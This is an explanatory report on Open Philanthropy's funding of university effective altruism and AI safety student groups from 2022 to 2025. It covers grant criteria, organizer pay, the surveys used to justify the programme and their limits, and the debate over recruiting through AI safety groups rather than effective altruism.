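# Open Philanthropy's funding of university effective altruism and AI safety groups, and its reasoning

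## How Open Philanthropy came to fund student groups and how the grants worked

Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is a large American grantmaker that gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. From 2022 to 2025 it ran the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run student groups on effective altruism, AI safety and a few related subjects, and covered the groups' costs.

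Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members have worked on global health, farm animal welfare and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many of those who work on existential risk subscribe to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy funded student groups from its longtermist budget.

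EA groups introduce students to effective altruism and its range of causes, while AI safety groups deal with the risks of advanced AI and do not ask members to accept effective altruism. In 2022, EA groups were the established form, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew of few student AI safety groups.

The grants came from a team first called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) and later Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page, the team mainly looks for people who "are or could eventually become helpful partners, critics, and grantees". Universities were an obvious place to find them, and the funder's 2020 survey had given its staff reason to think that student groups influenced careers.

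### Two other funders withdraw

Before the fellowship, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement's local groups, paid organizers at a few "focus universities", including Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. In 2022 CEA ended these programmes and referred organizers to Open Philanthropy if they wanted to be paid. It described the change as tactical and said it still thought as highly of the work.

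Its main reason was to give CEA's groups team more focus. The team had tried to serve focus universities, newly founded university groups, and city and national groups all at once. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, and the team was hiring just to keep up.

CEA's organizers at the focus universities also gave it its lowest ratings relative to other sources of support. In January 2022, CEA asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to score various kinds of support from 1 to 7. CEA's activities averaged 4.2 and other people's averaged 5.1. The gap was smaller among organizers of younger groups, at 4.8 against 5.4. The numbers are rough. CEA noted that it had divided its own work into finer categories than other people's, which may have lowered its averages, and that some of its retreats were meant for less involved students.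 The "other" support also included help from Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, which succeeded CEA, so the scores partly compare the two organizations.

The last reason was CEA's worry that if it appeared to "own" the whole field, nobody else would try anything different. It saw some evidence that this had already happened at the focus universities that year.

Funding for organizers then became more concentrated. In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, stopped taking applications from any university group that could apply to Open Philanthropy instead. The fund had been short of staff for months. Its managers also considered decisions about student organizers high-stakes and thought a funder with time for strategy should make them.

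The managers acknowledged that moving more decisions to Open Philanthropy would mean "a higher correlation of errors across funding decisions". If one main funder has a mistaken rule about whom to fund, the rule applies nearly everywhere, and an organizer it wrongly turns down will find it harder to get money from a second funder who judges separately. The managers accepted this because they expected closer ties between grants and strategy, because they wanted their limited time for other work, and because groups could still get money for everything the fund had been willing in principle to support. They also expected some applicants to find it more daunting to apply to a funder that controlled so much else.

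It is unclear how independent the two funders had been. The fund's managers expected Open Philanthropy to be stricter and thought this was probably right, but said their view was partly deference, since they had not thought much about university strategy themselves. Open Philanthropy also gave the fund $4.9 million in September 2022 to pass on as grants. Some of the correlation between the two funders therefore existed before the fund withdrew.

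Groups came to depend on Open Philanthropy for organizers' pay, but CEA still paid group expenses and ran the University Group Accelerator Program for new groups. The Infrastructure Fund still considered retreats and other projects that spanned several universities.

### Who could apply, and for what

Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of the capacity-building team explained the new fellowship in an August 2022 post and answered questions in the comments. Students and non-students could apply to work part-time or full-time with groups at any university in the world, except where the law made grants too difficult. CEA's programme had covered only selected universities.

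The grants also covered a wide range of subjects, including effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk, rationality (the study and practice of clear reasoning), forecasting and AI safety. EA groups focused mainly on present-day problems such as poverty were eligible too. Zabel hoped that groups on specific subjects would reach students who were not drawn to EA philosophy. By late 2024, Open Philanthropy described the scope as topics relevant to preventing global catastrophic risks, and its summary listed AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and forecasting.

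Applicants filled in a form about their background, the group, the work they planned and the hours they expected to put in, with a minimum of ten hours over a whole semester. The team might then interview those who passed a first screen, or send them further questions to answer in writing or on video. It took applications all year and aimed to decide within six weeks. It did not require experience or pay for work already done. A group leader could request money for helpers who worked less than ten hours a week, so the helpers did not have to apply separately.

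Each application had one primary evaluator. In August 2022 the evaluators were Bergal, Zabel, Bastian Stern, Eli Rose and Kasey Shibayama, who relied heavily on references and on advisers inside and outside the organization. So five people, with much the same informants, made most of the judgments that CEA and the Infrastructure Fund had previously helped to make.

Open Philanthropy usually gave the money to the individual organizer as a lump-sum grant, without making them an employee or contractor. The grant could include a stipend for the organizer's time and separate funding, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year, for group expenses such as food and supplies. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for instance by reading machine learning papers, but introductory material did not count.

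Open Philanthropy left nearly all other support for student groups to others. It offered no mentoring or retreats, and the Infrastructure Fund pointed out that its own monthly check-ins with grantees would have no equivalent at Open Philanthropy. Bergal planned to refer organizers to CEA's accelerator programme, EA Cambridge and the Global Challenges Project, which supported university groups. She also listed work that nobody had taken on, including teaching materials for groups outside effective altruism, residencies for new organizers and a search for people who could start groups. Anyone could apply for funding to do this work, but the bar would be high and applicants should start small, because bad advice to organizers could do harm.

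Zabel admitted that her team had set aside less staff time for student groups than CEA had, and she worried that slow decisions would delay good projects. CEA's organizers had asked for better support, but after the handover Open Philanthropy, by design, provided mostly money.

### What the evaluators looked for

Bergal gave four main criteria for organizers. They should be truth-seeking and open-minded, and they should understand their group's topic well or at least know the limits of their understanding. They should have enough social skill not to put people off, which she called a much lower bar than being outgoing. They should also genuinely care about the group. She added the last criterion after a reader objected that the original list would admit friendly, hardworking philosophers who did not act on their ideas. Bergal agreed, and said the team should try hard to screen out people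 who wanted to organize only for the money.

Bergal ranked ambition lower, among the qualities that were nice to have, along with conscientiousness, friendliness and strategic judgment. She suspected that she felt more strongly about this than others in the field. She argued that energy multiplies whatever an organizer passes on, so a driven person who half-understands the ideas will misrepresent them to more people than a lazier person would, drive away some of the most promising students, and do more damage to the movement's culture. She preferred a small core of members and a lot of serious discussion to constant recruitment, though she thought outreach deserved substantial time at the start of the year.

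A reader asked Bergal which quality she would raise among existing organizers if she could raise only one. She chose truth-seeking without much hesitation, largely because the movement had recently pushed ambition so hard. For organizers of local rationality groups, she would have chosen ambition instead.

She relaxed the standards on truth-seeking and understanding in three situations:

- The group had other core organizers who met the standards and wanted this person on board.
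- The person did operational work and did not deal with students.
- The group was far from the movement's centres, geographically and culturally.

She reasoned that in remote places fewer people had heard of the ideas, a better organizer was unlikely to turn up within a few years, and a weak one would have less effect on the wider community. The first two reasons concern the benefit to students there, but the third shows that much of the bar's purpose was to protect the existing community.

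By the time of the August 2022 post, the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. That month, the EA Infrastructure Fund put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68% and its own rate for university groups at just under 85%. Neither post explains the gap between 60% and 68%, which could reflect different dates or counting methods. By either figure, Open Philanthropy was stricter than the fund, unless its applicants were weaker.

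Bergal did not claim to know whether the bar was right. It might be too high if weak organizers did less harm than she feared, in which case the team should have funded more people and accepted some failures. It might also be too low, so that the grants were putting off the best students and reducing trust within the movement. The Infrastructure Fund had this sort of error in mind. In either case, few other funders were left to set a different bar.

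### Pay

Early in the programme, Open Philanthropy quoted stipends as full-time yearly salaries, to be scaled down for part-time work. By late 2024 it quoted hourly rates for part-time organizers. The middle column below converts the early salaries to hourly rates, assuming 2,080 hours a year (40 hours a week).

| Organizers | Early yearly range | The same per hour | Part-time rate, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
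| US undergraduates | $45,000–80,000 | about $22–38 | $21–27 |
| Other US organizers | $60,000–95,000 | about $29–46 | $25–32 |
| UK undergraduates | £31,800–47,800 | about £15–23 | £15–19 |
| Other UK organizers | £35,800–55,900 | about £17–27 | £18–23 |

The top of every pay range fell, while the bottom changed little except for US organizers who were not undergraduates. Full-time organizers in the US typically got $5,500 to $7,000 a month in late 2024, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance and up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise. But most grants went to people, largely students, who worked 15 hours a week or less.

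Open Philanthropy paid students for work that many would have done as volunteers. Bergal thought that people did better work when they were paid, and that seeing organizers paid showed other students they could do it without a large personal sacrifice. Zabel had heard many stories of promising people who were put off by low pay and did other things instead. She was also fairly confident that, other risks aside, raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a university 5 percentage points more likely to get a very strong group instead of a median one. In her example, the median group might have less than half as many strong members.

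The raise would cost an extra $6,750 for one organizer working 15 hours a week through a 30-week academic year. If each raise made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong, twenty raises would produce, on average, one more very strong group for a year, for $135,000. Whether that is worth the money depends on the value of a few more people in longtermist careers, and Zabel said that the team's internal estimates were rough and too sensitive to share easily. She was also unsure that the effect would be as large as 5 points, and called the higher pay an experiment to run for a few years.

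Zabel saw dangers in paying organizers. Higher pay attracts people who care less about the goal, and they are hard to identify because a group's results are difficult to measure and the team had limited time for vetting. Such people might also leave for a better offer or quietly turn the group to another purpose. Generous pay could also look frivolous, especially in a movement known for cost-effectiveness, and Zabel's response was to explain unusual choices openly instead of avoiding them. The team stopped paying part-time undergraduates at the end of 2024.

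### How much money, and to whom

From 2022 to April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million to members of the fellowship. The money went to organizers in more than 100 places, including Harvard, Oxford, IIT Delhi, the University of Cape Town, Lupane State University in Zimbabwe and a few city groups, or roughly $50,000 per place over the whole period. By comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million across all its programmes in 2022 alone.

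The published total is not broken down by type of group, and the list of places mostly gives only university names, so readers cannot work out from it how much went to EA groups and how much to AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the programme funded a large number of EA groups, but the public figures are no more specific than that.

Other grants also funded some student organizing. The Century Fellowship, which opened alongside the organizer programme, gave a few people early in their careers two years of support for work on the long-term future. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, the base award started at $100,000 a year, and fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for group expenses. Undergraduates could not normally hold the fellowship because it required full-time work. Zabel hoped it would help make community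 building an attractive career. Ambition, which Bergal ranked low for ordinary organizers, was one of the fellowship's four selection criteria, along with career stage, aptitude and commitment to high-impact work.

Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* lists eight fellows, with funding totalling $1,889,027 over two years. At least three had run student EA groups: Julia Karbing at Oxford, Olivia Jimenez at Columbia and Kuhan Jeyapragasan at Stanford. By then, Karbing and Jimenez were working to bring people into AI safety. Others were researchers, so the total does not measure spending on student groups. The programme closed to applicants in September 2023, after the team concluded that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, almost always made more sense.

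In August 2022, Jeyapragasan received a separate grant of $250,000. According to Open Philanthropy, he planned to travel to several US universities, cover the expenses of their EA groups, and pay organizers for time spent running the groups or advising students. The grant in effect made him a small funder who could make decisions on the spot.

### The pause of November 2022

Three months after the Infrastructure Fund warned about relying on one funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Foundation, a major new source of money for longtermist work. On 10 November 2022, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky announced in a post that it was pausing most new longtermist commitments. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and "Effective Altruism Community Growth", the budget line for the student grants.

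The pause covered student groups by default, although Karnofsky did not mention them. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and left its calls for applications open, but staff put off evaluating most new applications. Urgent grants could go ahead if they seemed very likely to clear the new bar, and small ones had the best chance, which probably helped some student organizers. On 30 January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky reported that the pause had ended about a month earlier. It probably delayed grants to student groups by several weeks around the end of the autumn term.

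The higher bar that came afterwards may have mattered more. Staff ranked the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and Open Philanthropy estimated that between 40% and 70% of that money would have met the new bar. Grants ranked between the 40% and 70% marks would qualify only under certain conditions, one being that they took little staff time to investigate. That condition could have hurt a programme of many small grants to individuals, each with its own evaluator, but Karnofsky did not say where the student grants ranked.

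## The evidence that student groups influence careers

Open Philanthropy based its case for paying organizers largely on a survey it ran in 2020, two years before the fellowship opened. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel designed the survey to find out what had brought promising people into longtermist work, so the team could fund more of whatever had helped.

### How the 2020 survey worked

Rose and Zabel invited 242 people, and 217 answered. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the invitations went mostly to people whom the team or its advisers knew and thought likely to have careers of especially high altruistic value. The advisers worked in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity. Their rough test for whom to recommend was whether they would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organization to prevent a magical ban on that person ever working in the field.

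The team wanted to learn about recent influences, so it favoured people whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017. This only partly worked, since the average respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thought most of the influences in the data dated from 2015 to 2018.

The questionnaire took perhaps three hours, and respondents got $200 or a donation to a charity of their choice. It first asked them to list anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, then to pick the four things that had mattered most. These questions were open-ended, so respondents could name a supportive family as well as an organization. After answering them, respondents saw a list of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism, one of which was "Local EA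 groups, including student groups".

Respondents rated how each of the 34 influences had affected them. "Slightly helped" earned an influence 1 point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Each respondent could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. Rose called the totals impact points. An influence's share is its net total divided by the net total for everything respondents rated.

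The unweighted version counts every respondent equally. For the weighted version, a few advisers gave each respondent a number, their best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career, and Rose multiplied the ratings by it:

share of an influence = sum of (weight × points for that influence) ÷ sum of (weight × points for all influences)

Suppose only two people answered. One has a weight of 10 and says a student group helped a lot, which is worth 10 points. The other has a weight of 100 and says a book helped, which is worth 3. The group gets 10 of 13 points (77%) without weighting, but 100 of 400 (25%) with it.

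Most of the real weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change the weighted results substantially. Rose reran the analysis without roughly the 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, who tended to be the people the advisers knew least about, and the main results hardly changed. But those respondents already had little effect on the weighted results, so leaving out the few respondents with the largest weights would be a harder test.

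### What groups scored

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group, and they named 66 different groups. These included city groups such as EA London and a few groups on particular subjects. Rose calculated points for each group separately and adjusted a few ratings based on what respondents wrote. Each row in the table includes the rows below it.

| Groups | Share of all group points, unweighted | Weighted |
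|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Four universities therefore had about 70% of student groups' points, whether weighted or unweighted. All the other student groups together had 20% of those points unweighted and 23% weighted. Open Philanthropy later funded organizers in more than 100 places, and the survey is much weaker evidence for funding so many than for paying organizers at Oxford.

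Rose acknowledged that the differences between universities partly reflected the ages of their groups. The four leading groups had existed for a long time, while some other top universities had no group until 2016 or later. This exaggerates the gap between universities but does not affect the total for all groups. Rose took the low scores at places like Princeton and MIT as a sign that groups there might have room to do much more. That may be right, but a low score could also mean that the group had been badly run or that students there had less use for one.

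In Bergal and Zabel's 2022 post, Zabel summarized the results differently. By the measure she thought most suitable, EA groups received 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all sources connected with effective altruism. Student groups received about two thirds to three quarters of that, or roughly 4–5% of the total.

That seems low, given that respondents picked EA groups more often than anything else when choosing their four top influences from a list of 34. But answers to the open question varied so much that an influence could rank high with few mentions. The organizations that came third, fourth and fifth were each named by fewer than 16 respondents.

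Impact points count small influences as well as large ones. A respondent who gave a student group the full 10 points might also have given 10 each to two organizations and 3 each to ten books, blogs and conferences, which would leave the group with 10 points out of 60. Respondents who never joined a group gave points only to other influences. Student groups got more than the 3% or so that each of the 34 influences would have received in an even split, but no influence got more than 10% of the points.

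The ranking of groups also depended on the question. On the weighted measures, EA groups came first or joint first when respondents answered freely, and fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Rose could not say which measures were more accurate and recommended giving them about equal weight. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a broader survey with about ten times as many respondents, local groups ranked fourth among the influences on people's ability to do good, behind personal contacts, the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and GiveWell, which recommends charities.

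### What a better group would be worth

In the survey, groups varied widely in how many promising people credited them, even among top universities. Zabel inferred that moderate differences in the quality of organizers could matter greatly, and she argued on that basis for raising their pay from $20 to $35 an hour.

The cost of $135,000 for one more very strong group assumes that organizers work 15 hours a week. At ten hours a week, or 300 hours a year, each raise would cost $4,500 and the total would fall to $90,000. Both the hours and the totals are illustrative. If a group had three paid organizers, the total would triple unless each raise separately improved the odds of a very strong group.

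Open Philanthropy kept its own estimates of a group's value private, but the test that advisers used for the survey implied that keeping a suitable person in the field was worth at least $150,000 in donations to a good organization. By that standard, groups costing $90,000 each would justify their cost if they added an average of 0.6 such people, or three for every five groups. This is a crude yardstick, since Rose expected advisers to interpret the test in different ways. It also assumes that the person would not have worked in the field without the group. If a group made only a tenth of that difference to each career, it would have to influence six people.

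Zabel's inference about organizers is also shaky. Oxford's group was old, and the university housed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that drew people interested in existential risk. Differences like these could explain much of the variation between universities even if all the organizers were equally good.

### What the groups caused

The survey reached people who were already doing longtermist work or considering it. Rose acknowledged that it was mostly "data about success stories" and captured little about people who left that path or never started. If a group helped five people into such careers and put off ten others, the survey would include at most the five. So it cannot measure a group's success rate or net effect, and it would largely miss the harm Bergal feared from weak organizers.

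In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours says it thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It has no figures for this, and it concedes that people who do not get involved are hard to survey.

The selection of respondents may also have favoured student groups. Advisers recommended people they knew, and some of the advisers worked at organizations on the list, which Rose named as a possible source of bias. If student groups are a good place to meet people who advise Open Philanthropy, the sample will contain too many group members whether or not the groups changed anyone's career.

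Asking people what influenced them also has problems. Rose suspected that respondents who saw an organization's name sometimes answered whether they liked it instead of whether it had helped. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so some respondents may have been reluctant to criticize things it funded. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth left an influence out of their top factors, then ranked it above one they had included.

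The list itself probably did not inflate groups' apparent influence, since they did better when respondents answered freely. Self-reports can also understate a group's influence. A member who met her future employer at a conference may credit the conference, even if the group sent her there.

Even accurate memories would not show what respondents would have done without the group. Students who attend a meeting about how to do the most good are already unusual, and some would have found the same ideas online a year later. The questionnaire asked whether something else could have had a similar effect, but the answers were not used in calculating impact points. Impact points are therefore good evidence that many people in these careers went through student groups and valued them, but much weaker evidence that the groups led them into those careers.

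About 7% of the survey's respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. MIT had some 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each, so MIT produced roughly twice as many respondents per undergraduate, even though its group had apparently achieved much less. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge. By this rough measure, the four universities with the highest-scoring groups produced fewer respondents per undergraduate than MIT and Yale.

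This does not show that the groups were useless. About two thirds of respondents had studied science, engineering or mathematics, which would favour MIT, and 7% of respondents is only about 15 people. But if groups were the main reason students entered this work, one would expect the four universities to do better.

Rose noted that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said this was an important part of how the group had affected them. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how groups affect ordinary members. This is less of a problem for the case for funding organizers, who may be among the people a group influences most. But the published results do not compare paid organizers with volunteers, and most of the influences predate the fellowship by at least four years.

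Rose ran no significance tests because the sample was small. A reader pointed out that each respondent had rated many things, which gave the data more statistical power than the number of respondents suggested. More power would help to rank the influences, but it would not provide a comparison group. Open Philanthropy might have created one by following students at universities where it had funded organizers and at others where it had turned them down. With so few cases, though, the result would have been noisy.

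### The 2023 survey and the case for more recruitment

The team ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal (2026) published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. She argued that many people whom AI safety research and policy organizations were hiring would do more good by bringing others into the field. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to take up the work for life almost doubles their own impact. This argument works only if people's careers are fairly easy to influence, and Bergal offered the surveys as evidence that they are.

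The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. They too named their four most important influences without a list to choose from. University groups were named most often, by 82 respondents (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%), and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of taking AI risk seriously (11%). At least one programme or organization that the team was funding was named by 60% of respondents.

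The 25% measures something different from the 4–5% from 2020. If everyone listed four influences, there were 1,316 listings, and 82 of them, or about 6%, were for university groups.

Bergal acknowledged that this survey shared several of the earlier one's problems. The team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruitment and training themselves, and respondents who knew the team was asking may have been more likely to mention things it funded. She wrote that the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data itself. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it too provides little evidence about the fellowship. The published figures also don't separate EA groups from AI safety groups.

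80,000 Hours cites the survey as evidence that efforts to build the AI safety field work, and gives the figure as "over 60%". This is not independent support, since 80,000 Hours receives funding from Bergal's team and came second in the results. Its article also shows how much estimates of impact depend on the missing comparison. Nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, and counts this as nearly 100 careers. By the same method, the 82 respondents who named university groups would represent about 8 careers at 10%, or 41 at 50%. The surveys don't show which percentage is closer to the truth.

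Bergal also published accounts from people whose work she considers valuable, though she admitted these were "to some extent cherry-picked". Some address what would have happened without the groups. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought the Harvard AI Safety Team had probably made a real difference, and that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had sped things up by perhaps six months. Both could reasonably list a student group among their top four influences, though a six-month speedup is a much smaller effect than a whole career.

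Most objections in the comments assumed that such work changes careers but questioned whether the changes do good. One reader expected that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at research than AI systems, and favored putting less effort into beginners. Another replied that very little of the good people do in the field comes from their research, and the first reader agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communication. Someone also responded to worries about short timelines by saying that some university students begin useful work within a year of getting involved.

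Someone else had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked whether anyone counted the value of what these people would otherwise do. Others replied that AI safety needs many kinds of skill, and that two doctors with public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Two good examples do not settle the question, particularly for students, whose alternative careers have not begun and are hard to value.

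A more serious criticism was that earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. The main reply was that anyone who counts such indirect harms should also count, as a benefit, the whole movement that now works on these risks. Whether the movement has done more good than harm depends on how much it sped up AI and how much its warnings helped, and nobody in the discussion tried to measure either.

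Commenters offered some data on a narrower worry, that people who enter through AI safety end up making AI more powerful. One cited an alumni survey from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in which 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. That is about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety, not counting the independent researchers. Another, who referred to MATS's graduates as "our alumni", cited longer-term data showing one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, or about 12 per 100. Nobody offered similar figures for student groups, whose members are generally earlier in their careers and may go on to a much wider range of jobs.

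## The case for groups about AI safety rather than effective altruism

Most of the early survey evidence for student groups concerned EA groups. But when the fellowship opened in 2022, Zabel already thought that students worried about AI did not need effective altruism, and that other groups might reach people whom EA groups missed. She argued this briefly in the August 2022 announcement and more fully in a memo she had written for a retreat that July, which she published almost a year later, lightly edited, as *EA and Longtermism* (2023).

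### What a recruit has to believe

Many people who work on AI risk started with effective altruism. Some then became longtermists, because most of the people anyone could help may live in the distant future. They concluded that preventing human extinction was one of the best things they could do, and that AI was one of the most likely causes of extinction.

Zabel thought a newcomer would find this route complicated and "conjunctive", meaning it depends on accepting several claims together. If there were four steps, and 60% of the people who reached each one accepted it, only about 13% would accept all four.

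Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few decades already has a reason to prevent it, since they and their families would die too. Zabel pointed out that a huge number of popular books and films are about saving the world, and audiences need no philosophy to see why that matters. The danger is large even without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 80 million deaths on average.

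She also imagined her colleagues waking up with no memory of their movement and hearing about AI risk for the first time. She doubted that they would choose to recruit people through effective altruism, and thought most would probably just try to warn the relevant people about AI.

Her explanation for the longer route was partly historical. When AI risk seemed remote, people were more likely to need something like longtermism to put it ahead of other problems. By 2022 AI had visibly advanced and more credible people had argued that it was dangerous. COVID-19 had also made human-caused pandemics easier to take seriously and shaken confidence in the institutions that were supposed to handle them. When Zabel published the memo in 2023, she added that AI progress now seemed a stronger reason than the others.

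She attributed the rest to habit and self-interest. She thought people who had come to these problems through effective altruism assumed that what had persuaded them would persuade others. They also enjoyed the company of the people it attracted, and many had gained status in the movement. She countered that "we need to win on these problems."

This makes it plausible that longtermists overrated the EA route, but it doesn't show by how much. The route could still work even if nobody would design it from scratch, and it had been bringing in recruits for about a decade.

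### What other groups might do better

Zabel suspected that the field was losing good people who found effective altruism too philosophical or utilitarian, or who disliked its culture. They might agree with the ideas but then do something else, though she had seen only hints of this. One commenter, Vanessa, roughly fit the description. She works on technical AI safety and called preventing an AI catastrophe a life mission, but she rejected longtermism and utilitarian morality. Zabel also noted that people with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare, and she expected the same to be possible in AI safety.

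Other students might accept the philosophy but prefer to study one subject in depth. Bergal and Zabel reported that groups tended to be strongest when their organizers knew the subject well and cared about it. A student who knows a lot about machine learning and little about global poverty might run an excellent AI safety group but a mediocre EA group.

Zabel also worried about honesty, because it felt "a bit dicey" to her to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Some of her colleagues had similar concerns. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger set up a working group on whether the movement should recruit more for particular causes. In Stern's *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023), six of eight respondents agreed that a significant fraction of EA outreach problematically understated its concern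 with existential risk. A reader of Zabel's post replied that it could also be dishonest for recruiters to use arguments that they didn't find the most compelling themselves. An AI safety group could have the same problem if its organizers were longtermists who didn't say so.

Separate groups might also reduce friction within the movement. People who study wild animal suffering may want to talk freely about whether insects are conscious, while people who work on government policy may need the movement to look respectable. Some people in global health and animal welfare felt that the focus on existential risk was hurting their reputations and crowding them out of conferences. Zabel also cited Buck Shlegeris's argument that when several causes share a group, it is socially awkward for members to say that their own cause matters far more than the others.

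She thought a paid organizer would look less odd in an AI safety group than in a movement known for helping the poor cheaply, because people associate AI with a well-paid industry. An AI safety group also doesn't implicitly claim to be the best possible use of money.

Few groups of this kind existed in August 2022, so Bergal and Zabel expected to learn a lot by funding some. They were excited about the Harvard AI Safety Team, an early example.

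### How far Zabel wanted to go

Zabel presented her 2023 argument as a hypothesis and said it was not Open Philanthropy's official position. She proposed a "medium-sized reallocation" away from EA recruiting for a few years. She still wanted a strong EA route because she expected it to keep attracting good people, and she did not want to retire the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" where they were accurate. She favoured new courses, events and groups, but was unsure about a separate online forum for existential risk, which might compete with the EA one.

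Her preferred label was also broader than AI safety. She wanted to introduce people to existential risk and to technologies that could transform society, and to do some recruiting directly into AI or biosecurity. One commenter, David Nash, thought she should give more weight to recruiting for specific fields, because more people, especially senior professionals, were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a whole.

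Another commenter, Arepo, objected that "existential risk" was a less transparent label than Zabel supposed, because recruits who joined to stop themselves and their families from dying might be surprised to find little interest in a nuclear war that killed 90% of people. With "AI safety", students can at least tell from the name what the group is about.

### Objections and replies

Zabel thought the best argument against her position was effective altruism's record of bringing people into the work. She knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity risks who had come to it through concern about existential risk alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. Jelle Donders, a commenter, gave this record as a main reason for scepticism.

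Effective altruism may have supplied so many of the field's recruits because the movement had put most of its effort into EA recruiting. A route that received nine tenths of the effort and produced nine tenths of the recruits would be no better than the alternatives. Zabel admitted that effective altruism had supplied a surprisingly large fraction of the field even allowing for this, but without figures for the effort spent on each route, it is hard to say how much better EA recruiting had done.

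Ollie Base worried about settling on a message too early. If effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people that some charities were extremely effective, so they should earn money and donate it, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI risk. Base also said that people have a financial reason not to disagree with funders, and was objecting partly to set a better norm.

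Zabel accepted that priorities might change, but thought it unlikely that AI risk would stop looking like a plausible top priority. Base conceded that priorities had not changed much recently. A movement also needs some people to look for the next priority, but not every AI researcher has to do so. Because Zabel's proposal kept EA groups, the objection is weaker against it than against replacing them.

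Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction would keep people committed for long. Laing argued that religions, socialism and the civil rights movement had deep philosophies behind them, whereas many people would agree that extinction was bad and then do nothing about it. Laing suggested that someone start a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists, and see how it did.

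Zabel's example of farm animal welfare counts against this, since many people have contributed to that field without effective altruism. AI safety groups were also a partial version of Laing's experiment, though some of their organizers came from the EA movement. In job adverts for a hiring round that Open Philanthropy (2023) announced that September, the capacity-building team reported "strong early results" from groups whose members spent a lot of time reading about AI alignment and doing research on it. The team gave no figures, and the groups were too new to show whether members would stay in the field for decades.

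A reader of Stern's post said that a narrower movement might also lose donors. Much of the money for AI safety came from people whom effective altruism had persuaded to give to the most valuable causes. An AI safety group may produce good researchers without producing many such donors.

Donders also worried about how people in the field would reason. Unlike someone committed to doing the most good, someone committed only to existential risk has no reason to switch causes if another comes to seem more important. Donders feared that people in a single-cause movement would become more dogmatic, compare causes less, and understand the assumptions behind their own cause less well.

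Zabel partly agreed. She could imagine that the welfare of digital minds might come to matter more than preventing AI from acting against human interests, and that the two might conflict. People who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful from an EA point of view. She still thought the case for reaching them was stronger. This drawback also matters more for a grantmaker who chooses between causes than for an engineer who tests AI models. A group with a broad label may still not discuss causes openly. Another reader of Stern's post mentioned existing concerns that EA student groups pushed AI safety as clearly the most important cause.

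In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (November 2023), Barnes objected to a related change, noting that several organizations, including Open Philanthropy, had begun to talk about global catastrophic risks instead of longtermism. Global catastrophic risks are risks of events that could endanger billions of people, whether or not humanity would recover. Many longtermists think a disaster that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills 99% of people and allows a recovery, because only the first ends humanity's future. For people alive today, the two are almost equally bad.

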